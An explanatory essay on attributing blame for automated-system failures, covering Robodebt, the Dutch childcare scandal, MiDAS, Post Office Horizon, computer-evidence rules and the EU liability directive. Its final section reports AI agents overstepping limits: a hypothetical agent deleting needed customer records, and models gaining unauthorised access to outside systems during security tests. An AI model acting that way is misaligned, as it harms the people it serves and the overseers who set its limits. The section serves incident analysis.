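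Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). Government lawyers had doubted the method before the Robodebt scheme began, but for most of the time it ran, the public argument was about whether welfare recipients had declared their income correctly.

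### How averaging created debts

Australian law ties these benefits to what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients report their earnings fortnightly. DHS also obtained employers' pay records from the tax office, but these often gave only a total for the financial year. Comparing these records with recipients' reports produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Glenn (2017), then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, explained in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that DHS staff used to investigate only the 20,000 or so most suspicious cases. Staff could use legal powers to get pay details from employers.

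Under Robodebt, DHS expected to review about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. It stopped asking employers and left recipients to find the evidence.

1. The system sent a letter asking the recipient to confirm or correct the employer's figure online.
2. If the recipient did not reply, or left gaps, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the employment period.
3. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and treated any excess as a debt.
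4. DHS took the money from later benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

Suppose someone earns $13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 with no income. The employer reports $13,000 for the whole year. Averaging assigns $500 to every fortnight, including those in which the person earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above a $150 allowance (illustrative figures), the software finds an overpayment of

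(500 − 150) × 0.5 = $175 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $2,275, which a 10 per cent "recovery fee" could raise to $2,502.50, even though the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging is sometimes accurate, and it sometimes errs in the recipient's favour. The table shows four people who each earned $13,000 in the year and declared it correctly. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight.

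| Pattern of work | Correct cut in benefit | Cut by averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked 13 fortnights, then claimed for 13 | $0 | $2,275 | False debt of $2,275 |
| Claimed all year, earned $500 every fortnight | $4,550 | $4,550 | No error |
| Claimed all year, earned $1,000 in 13 fortnights | $5,525 | $4,550 | No debt, and a cut $975 too small |
| Claimed all year, earned $3,250 in four fortnights | $2,000 | $4,550 | False debt of $2,550 |

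The person in the last row loses the whole benefit in each of four fortnights, but no more, however high the pay. Averaging spreads the surplus pay over fortnights in which the person really was poor. The method therefore did the most damage to people who moved in and out of work, whom the benefit exists to help.

### What officials did with the warnings

Officials had received at least six warnings before the government announced on 19 November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

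| Warning | Date | Months before the method ended |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from government lawyers | November 2014 | 60 |
| Press reports and complaints | December 2016 | 35 |
| Tribunal ruling that averaging was unlawful | March 2017 | 32 |
| Draft advice from an outside law firm | August 2018 | 15 |
| Advice on a case in the Federal Court | March 2019 | 8 |
| Opinion of the Solicitor-General | September 2019 | 2 |

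Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland who led a royal commission into the scheme, gives the fullest account. Her overview appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In late 2014 DHS described its plan to the Department of Social Services (DSS), which oversaw welfare policy. DSS's lawyers replied that the law depended on actual fortnightly income, so averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 DHS told the responsible ministers that the law would have to change. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet paper in which they left out averaging and wrote that no legislation was needed. Holmes thought nobody closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much.

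Eleven years after the Cabinet paper, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials by telling them the system would not use averaging.

In a 2015 trial, only about 40 per cent of recipients got in touch after a letter, so DHS could expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. Some recipients had moved house since they last claimed. The letters also left out the compliance team's phone number to push people online. In September 2016 DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week, and by late January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had reviewed.

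By then newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, explained the averaging error to the minister in December 2016. DHS paused the online system in January, about a month after the outcry began, but only to improve how it treated recipients. The system resumed after the Ombudsman reported in April, still using averaging.

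More than half of the eventual 433,000 victims received their debts after January 2017. By then, the government had accused 99,404 people through the online system, and in an earlier phase staff had applied the same approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. Even if each of those cases had produced an averaged debt against a different person, the total would have been fewer than 200,000 people.

Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal sometimes won. A ruling of 8 March 2017 explicitly found averaging unlawful, according to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. DHS corrected the individual debts and otherwise ignored the rulings. It could have asked DSS to appeal to the tribunal's higher level, but an appeal might have produced a decision harder to ignore. The lower level did not publish its decisions, so other recipients had no way of knowing about them.

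In 2018 DSS finally asked a law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging was lawful. In August the firm advised in a draft that it was not. Nobody asked the firm to finish the draft, and nobody acted on it.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the Masterton case, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging had no legal basis. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, which confirmed the problem in September. Deanna Amato's case was due for a hearing when the government conceded, according to The Canberra Times' *Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. In November 2019, the court declared by consent that averaged income could not establish a debt.

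### The argument about recipients

Ministers presented the scheme as protecting taxpayers from people who took too much. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Holmes heard evidence that there was very little welfare fraud. She found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister during the outcry, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

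The scheme's procedure rested on the same suspicion. Officers had previously needed evidence to raise a debt, but DHS moved the burden of proof to recipients, who now needed evidence to avoid one. It asked them for details of jobs up to five years old, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. DHS also added a fee to the debts on the assumption that recipients had failed to report a change in income, which averaging cannot show.

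In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blame for a machine's failure shifts to its operator, which protects the machine's reputation. In the Centrelink case, the people the system harmed also did part of the operator's work. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the Ombudsman, who wrote that the project had moved "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. A recipient who misunderstood the screen could therefore seem to have caused the false debt.

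The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 kept attention on recipients. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" at the time. The false debt of $2,275 would pass that test, because DHS has only the annual total and the software does the sum correctly. He also objected to critics who called 20 per cent the system's error rate. It was the share of cases in which DHS raised no debt after contact with the recipient, and was similar under the old manual process. He was right that this was not an error rate, but the true rate could have been much higher, because the 20 per cent left out everyone who never replied or could not find old payslips.

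Glenn criticised DHS for unclear letters, poor planning and overloaded phone lines. He made eight recommendations, including better explanations, help with finding evidence and support for vulnerable people. These changes would have made false debts easier to disprove, but DHS could still have raised such debts.

The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality, partly because officials had misled him. DSS first gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When his office asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely said the plan had changed since. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled him. He made his decision even though, in Holmes's view, the officials' explanation made little sense on its face. For more than two years ministers cited his report as proof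 that the scheme was lawful.

In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, but DHS persuaded him not to mention it in his follow-up report. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported in April that the department had made "significant progress" on the recommendations. Seven months later the government abandoned the method.

### The department as its own regulator

In the other cases, a regulator separate from the company could order a correction, as the FAA could with Boeing's 737 MAX and California's DMV could with Cruise. With Robodebt, the same government expected the savings, wrote the legal advice, held the data and chose which rulings to follow. Its 2015 budget counted on $1.7 billion over five years from the package of measures that included the scheme.

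The outside checks on the system had gaps that helped DHS. The Ombudsman could only recommend changes, and depended on the departments for documents. The tribunal could cancel a debt but not the method behind it. The Federal Court could rule on the method, but only if someone brought a case and pursued it to a ruling. DHS could give Masterton the result she wanted, and remove the reason for a ruling, by cancelling her debt. Private companies also settle cases they might lose, but a carmaker that settles is still regulated by NHTSA.

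The one advantage of state ownership is that the government can stop a system without a regulator having to prove a defect or anyone having to persuade a manufacturer to recall it. Once ministers accepted that averaging was unlawful, they could stop it with an announcement, and six months later they promised refunds to everyone affected.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which address the conflict of interest directly. Holmes recommended that Cabinet papers include any legal advice on whether a proposal needs a change in the law. She wanted the tribunal's successor to publish its important welfare rulings, and departments to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. For automated decisions, she asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework and a body with the power to audit the systems. She also recommended that agencies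 publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them; with Robodebt's rules, an expert could have worked out the $2,275 example in minutes.

### Refunds, findings and the position in 2026

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund averaged debts that people had repaid and cancel those they had not. Holmes put the refunds at $746 million and the debts written off at $1.751 billion. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by the banking regulator, APRA. A class action settlement, which a court approved in 2021, gave victims a further $112 million in compensation.

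The royal commission published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, which reopened the question of compensation. Two victims sought to overturn the earlier settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to $475 million more, plus costs, and the court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Victims can take a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS. Gordon Legal, the law firm that administers the settlement, expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the method ended, according to *New robodebt class action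 settlement*, a notice from Services Australia, the agency that replaced DHS.

Blame is still in dispute. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he had relied on his department, whose budget submission contained 51 proposals, and found no corrupt conduct by him. In March 2026, Morrison welcomed this as a rejection of Holmes's findings (*Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, 2026). The anti-corruption commission found corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but did not refer them for prosecution, because their admissions to it could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

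This argument has not delayed the repair, which came before any of the findings, but the same cannot be said of rules for automation. By February 2026 the government had carried out Holmes's recommendations on most Cabinet legal advice and on dealings with the Ombudsman. But in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated government decisions.

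### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance and, for years, treated many who made small mistakes as fraudsters. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a nursery charged €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000 and a parent could prove payment of only €1,900 of the remaining €2,000, the tax office could demand the whole €10,000 back over the missing €100. It also used software to select applications for checks, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

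Here the software influenced whom officials suspected, but the ruinous debts came from a strict reading of the law. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax office could demand a smaller sum. Parents who had gone to court before then lost because of that reading, and their lawyers had no hidden calculation to expose.

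Warnings went unheeded in the Netherlands too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The national ombudsman criticised its treatment of the same group that August. The memo did not become public until 2020. A parliamentary inquiry reported that December, under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before an election. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but tens of thousands applied and compensation was still unfinished years later. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in December 2024.

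### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. One of its methods resembled Robodebt's. It spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over the weeks, so a person who had worked for only part of the quarter could seem to have hidden income. The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and treated failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment.

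The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases in which the computer alone had found fraud, and reversed 93 per cent of them. Of the cases in which staff had also played some part, about 44 per cent were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Human involvement seems to have halved the error rate, although staff may have handled different kinds of case.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after it started and four months after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It settled that case in 2017. Compensation took longer because the state argued that people could not sue it for damages. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected that argument in July 2022. The state agreed to pay $20 million that autumn, and a court approved the settlement in January 2024.

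### Savings, politics or doubt about the cause

Those who regard Robodebt as a budget scandal can point out that nobody needed more evidence of what was wrong. DSS's lawyers had seen the problem in 2014, and simple arithmetic shows that averaging misstates irregular income. Holmes described officials going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission listed an unrealistic timetable and unreasonable pressure from a senior DHS official among the main causes of Withnell's conduct. On this account, the dispute over recipients' honesty was only a public defence of a decision ministers had made for other reasons.

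The expected savings are a better explanation for why the scheme began than for why it lasted. DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, and it became clear that the scheme would never save what ministers had promised. Meanwhile, admitting the mistake became more expensive. The government collected $751 million over about 52 months, so the eventual refund bill grew by an average of $14 million a month. Officials therefore had more to lose from a court ruling in 2019 than in 2017, though no public record shows that anyone kept the scheme going for this reason.

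Ignorance also played a part. The commission wrote of "profound ignorance" of welfare law in the DHS branch that designed the scheme. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the 2021 settlement, saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to believe in a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. He had not seen the documents that the royal commission later published. Ignorance is a much better excuse for 2015 than for the period after the tribunal rulings, and Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless wrongdoing was stronger from 2017 onwards.

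Even so, the argument over recipients probably prolonged the scheme. The Ombudsman's report gave ministers the answer they needed for the critics of early 2017. Officials took a serious personal risk by misleading him, which suggests they thought an honest reply would endanger the scheme. If he had questioned its legality in April 2017, the government might have asked for the Solicitor-General's opinion then. When it did get one, it dropped averaging within two months. The misdirected argument could account for as much as 31 months of delay, but the true figure may be much lower, because a department that ignored the tribunal might have ignored the Ombudsman too.

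Politics explains more of the Dutch case. Strictness towards suspected fraud was open policy, supported by parliament and approved by the highest court, so a quicker finding about the tax office's software would probably not have saved many parents. In Michigan, the lawsuit seems to have mattered most. The state fought for seven years over its duty to pay, but it had switched off the automated findings before most of that fight began.

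## When courts presume the computer is right

Robodebt's recipients had to disprove debts that software had calculated. In England, people accused of crimes based on computer records face a similar task, because criminal courts presume that the computer was working properly. The burden of proof may affect how long disputes over blame last, since the side that wins when the cause is unknown has little reason to look for it. The best test of this is the prosecution of British sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run local post offices.

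### From certificate to presumption

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, recommended repealing section 69. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, which the section did little to address. As networks grew, it was also becoming harder to find a witness who could vouch for every machine involved. The section sometimes blocked reliable evidence. In one drink-driving case, a court overturned a conviction because the clock in the breath-testing machine was wrong, although the alcohol reading was unaffected.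 The House of Lords restored the conviction.

Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, effective 2000. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the time. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working.

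This standard is easy to meet for someone with access to the machine's records. But a sub-postmaster usually had only a screen showing a shortfall, which looked the same whether the cause was theft or a software fault.

### How Horizon created shortfalls

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999. The system, run by the technology company Fujitsu, recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. Sub-postmasters regularly counted what they had, and the Post Office usually made them pay any shortfall.

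A fault could therefore create a debt without any money going missing. In October 2015, staff at Dalmellington in Scotland were recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. They pressed "Enter" several times, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. The false shortfall was

(4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000

Other faults were much harder to spot than four identical entries. One stopped a counter terminal from sharing its records with the branch's other terminals, so staff could unknowingly enter the same transfer twice. A Fujitsu engineer wrote in 2006 that this problem had existed for years and affected several branches most weeks.

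From 2005, sub-postmasters could no longer set aside a disputed shortfall while somebody looked into it. They had to pay it or accept it as a debt before starting the next accounting period. Some declared cash they did not have, hoping the error would correct itself. That was false accounting, which the Post Office could prosecute even if a software fault had caused the shortfall.

### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

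Prosecutors charged more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of the cases, using the right of any person or company in England to start a private prosecution. It was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it depended on Horizon for its accounts.

In January 2007 the Post Office won a civil case against Lee Castleton, who had run a branch in Bridlington, over a shortfall of about £26,000. The judge held that Castleton had the burden of disproving the accounts because he had signed them. Castleton, who could not afford a lawyer, went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs.

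Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her expert suggested ways Horizon might have failed but could not show that any had happened at her branch. Judges declined to halt the case over records that the defence had not received. Around the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a newly found fault that had produced wrong accounts in dozens of branches. They warned in their notes that it could affect legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. A Post Office lawyer received a report on the fault days before the trial, but Misra's lawyers did not. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

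In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Gareth Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence against Misra and others, had known of faults and not told the courts. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but convicted sub-postmasters did not receive Clarke's advice until November 2020.

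A group of 555 people, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, had meanwhile sued the Post Office in the High Court. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the victims, said the Post Office spent more than £100 million on its defence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. Days later, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software faults had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

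### After the judgment

Overturning the convictions took much longer. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but by January 2024 the courts had quashed only 93 of the more than 900, and many people had not appealed. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry that month, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. It took effect on 24 May 2024, 53 months after the December 2019 judgment, and Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

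A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume covered the human cost and compensation, and concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. The Department for Business & Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025), published that October, accepted nearly all of the volume's 19 recommendations.

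### Was the presumption to blame?

The objection to the presumption is that it let the Post Office win cases without showing that Horizon worked. Each conviction also made the next defendant look less believable, and requests for fault records looked speculative because the law already assumed there was no fault.

However, the Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate properly and disclose evidence. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose anything that might reasonably help the defence. Many defendants also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge, and the prosecution then did not have to prove that the computer was reliable.

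The old safeguard in section 69 might not have helped much either. For years after its repeal, Fujitsu staff signed witness statements declaring, in almost the same words as the section, that the system had been operating properly. A court applying section 69 might have accepted such a statement as sufficient. There is more direct evidence from Capture, Horizon's predecessor, which some branches used in the 1990s and which Lord Beamish describes as unreliable. The Post Office obtained convictions in Capture cases even though section 69 was in force. There are probably fewer than 30 of these cases, and the first has gone to the Court of Appeal. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office opposed that appeal, although an influential group told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

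The presumption probably lengthened the dispute, but withheld evidence seems to have mattered more. The 555 claimants won without any change to the presumption, after obtaining Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted handing over.

### Reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between 21 January and 15 April 2025. It wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude what a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. That boundary is debatable because software also calculates breathalyser readings. The ministry was concerned that having to prove every device reliable could slow the huge number of routine prosecutions, especially of drivers. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that both section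 69 and the presumption were outdated because police now use systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

Peers tried to abolish the presumption through a bill on victims and courts. Under the version they debated on 10 March 2026, a court could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for sub-postmasters since the early years of the scandal, said that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt, according to Parallel Parliament.

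The minister, Baroness Levitt, persuaded the peers to withdraw the amendment. Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026) records that she proposed instead to invite the committee that writes criminal court rules to require more disclosure where computer evidence could decide a case. She argued that rules bind prosecutors and judges, and that the committee could write them much faster than Parliament could pass a law.

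On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed a draft and considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved the draft, with changes, for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as a way to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which suggests a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect on 5 October without the proposed change.

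By then almost 82 months had passed since the High Court judgment. The attribution dispute cannot explain much of that time, because ministers had long accepted that Horizon was at fault. A better explanation is that a strict rule would burden every court to prevent a rare disaster. American rule-makers have also been cautious. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put off a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for more study (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

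### The European Union's opposite design

The European Union has moved in the other direction for people injured by products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, except for open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that the maker was careless.

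A court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
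- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The court must also presume that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. In technically complex cases, it must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

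| Rule | Who must act first | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The side relying on the computer | The computer worked properly, or its faults did not matter |
| English presumption since 2000 | The side disputing the computer | The software may have been faulty |
| Amendment that peers withdrew in 2026 | The side relying on the computer, if there is a reasonable challenge | The evidence is reliable |
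| EU directive | The injured person | The claim is plausible, which obliges the maker to disclose evidence |

### One claim, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer sells the hospital pump in an EU country in 2027, and the accident with the slipped clip and the silenced alarm happens there.

1. The patient sues the manufacturer within three years of learning about the injury, the defect and who was responsible.
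2. Hospital records show that the dose rose just after the signal failed. This makes the claim plausible, so the court orders the manufacturer to produce its alarm tests, complaints from other hospitals and the software's rules for a missing signal.
3. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it complies, the patient can use the documents to prove a defect, or argue that raising the dose after losing the signal was an obvious malfunction.
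4. Brain damage is a typical result of an overdose, so the court presumes that the defect caused it.
5. If the software had learned its dosing rule from data and nobody could explain its decision, the patient could rely on the presumption for complex cases.
6. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumptions, perhaps with a log showing that somebody had set the dose by hand. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

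The nurse's mistake does not reduce the patient's compensation, because the directive allows a reduction only for the fault of the injured person or someone they are responsible for. The manufacturer may still seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, but the patient does not have to wait for them to settle who was more to blame.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the earlier calculation, there was a 49 per cent chance that separate alarm tones would have prevented the injury, just too low to win an ordinary civil claim. Under the directive, once the patient had shown that the shared tone was a defect that typically leads to such injuries, the manufacturer would have to prove that it probably made no difference. If everyone accepted the 49 per cent figure, the manufacturer would narrowly succeed. But real courts have no such figure,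 and when the evidence leaves the question open, the patient would win instead of the manufacturer.

The presumption for complex cases may help claimants less than it appears to. If "likely" means more likely than not, a claimant who can show that a defect was likely would win without the presumption in a country that uses that standard of proof. The presumption should help more in countries such as Germany, where a civil judge normally has to be convinced.

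Disclosure rules like these might have changed the Horizon dispute much more, because withholding Fujitsu's error log would have led a court to presume that the software was defective. But the directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover a false debt by itself, so the sub-postmasters could not have used it to recover most of what they lost.

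### The AI law that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. A draft from the Council of the European Union described it as common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims based on fault. It could have helped people sue an organisation that used an AI system carelessly, including for some losses that the product directive leaves out. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it that October.

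Industry groups had argued that the AI proposal would add legal uncertainty on top of the EU's other AI rules. They also objected to the product directive, warning that claimants could use disclosure to obtain trade secrets and that "excessive difficulties" was vague enough to cover almost any complicated software. Courts can restrict who sees the disclosed material, which weakens the trade-secret objection, but judges will have to work out the meaning of "excessive" case by case.

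Consumer groups thought both laws too weak. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wanted the maker to bear the burden of proof from the start. It also criticised the AI proposal for requiring victims to prove fault, though it later objected when the Commission withdrew it without a replacement. BEUC's concern about proof is reasonable, because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them, as Mondaq's *Defective by design* points out.

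### Do easier claims bring faster regulation?

Lawsuits have sometimes forced a change when no regulator did. Claimants exposed the faults in Horizon, Michigan stopped its automated fraud findings four months after claimants sued, and two Federal Court cases helped end Robodebt. A public body ran each of these systems, and no independent regulator could simply order it to stop. Toyota and Tesla, by contrast, issued their main recalls before the verdicts against them. Litigation therefore seems to help most where regulation is weakest, although these few famous cases cannot establish a rule.

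Research on American light aircraft suggests that holding manufacturers liable may not always improve safety. In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving aircraft more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that the change was associated with an accident probability about 14 per cent lower, perhaps because pilots and owners took more care. They did not study how quickly regulators acted, and a hospital patient has much less control over a pump than a pilot has over an aircraft.

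The EU directive could either speed up or delay repairs. A court may treat a recall as evidence that a product was defective, so a manufacturer facing many claims has a reason to resist a recall. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a quick software fix is less risky for the company than a formal recall.

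Claims could also help regulators by revealing internal records, unless a settlement or confidentiality order keeps them secret. No evidence on the directive's effects exists yet, and injuries from newly sold products will take years to produce judgments. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, so regulators will at least be able to read those.

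## What the disputes imply for AI incidents

Incidents in which an AI model is involved in harm share many conditions with the older cases. The company usually holds the records, as Tesla does after a crash. The person nearest the failure may be blamed, as the 737 MAX pilots were, and the company can often show that this person broke its terms of use. Few regulators can block a model before release, so most have to act after it is in use.

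AI incidents also involve some new conditions. Usually a developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product and writes standing instructions for it, and a user types the request. Any of them can change the outcome, and each usually sees only part of the record. Robodebt's software made the same mistake whenever it received the same figures, and an expert could have found the faulty rule in minutes. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers, and no programmer wrote a rule that an expert could look up.

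The records may also disappear early. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan noted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, kept users' inputs and the model's replies for 30 days by default. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also let some approved customers have nothing stored.

With a log and the same version of the model, investigators can sometimes repeat an AI failure hundreds of times and change one thing. They can't do this with an air crash, for example to see what would have happened if the airliner had a second sensor.

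### Rerunning a failure

The method best suits AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks themselves, such as by running code or using websites. Most attempts to explain an agent's failure rely on a person or another model reading the log afterwards. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a reader of the log cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. It cites a study of 150 runs in which failure to check the work, a supposed cause of trouble, was also common in successful runs.

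Suppose that an accountancy firm's agent deletes 4,000 customer records that the firm needed. An employee had asked it to "clear out the old accounts". The deployer had not told the agent to ask before deleting anything, and the developer had trained the model to finish tasks without interrupting people. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the files, the conversation and the exact model version as they were just before the deletion.
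2. Let the agent continue 200 times with nothing changed, because the original run may not have been typical.
3. Change one factor and run it another 200 times.
4. Restore that factor, change a different one and repeat.

| What the investigator changes | Runs with a deletion, out of 200 | Share of deletions the change would have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 (30%) | – |
| The employee describes the old accounts more precisely | 50 (25%) | 17% |
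| The deployer tells the agent to ask before deleting | 6 (3%) | 90% |
| The developer supplies a version trained to ask more often | 24 (12%) | 60% |

The 90 per cent is (30 − 3) ÷ 30. The calculation assumes that a change never causes a new deletion. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one event can have several causes. They measure cause, not blame. If the developer had promised deployers that its model always asked first, much of the blame would move to the developer, but the percentages would stay the same.

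The employee's 17 per cent is weak evidence, because chance alone often produces a gap like the one between 60 and 50 deletions. Confirming a real difference of that size would take about 1,250 runs of each version. *ReplayRCA* (2026) also controls for the effects of rerunning. It replaces one step in a failed run, lets the agent continue, and compares the outcome with a placebo in which the agent repeats its original step through the same procedure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) lets the model choose one step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes changes.

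### What reruns showed in a real case

Anthropic used reruns to investigate incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by a partner company left the connection open. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what a model wrote about its own beliefs.

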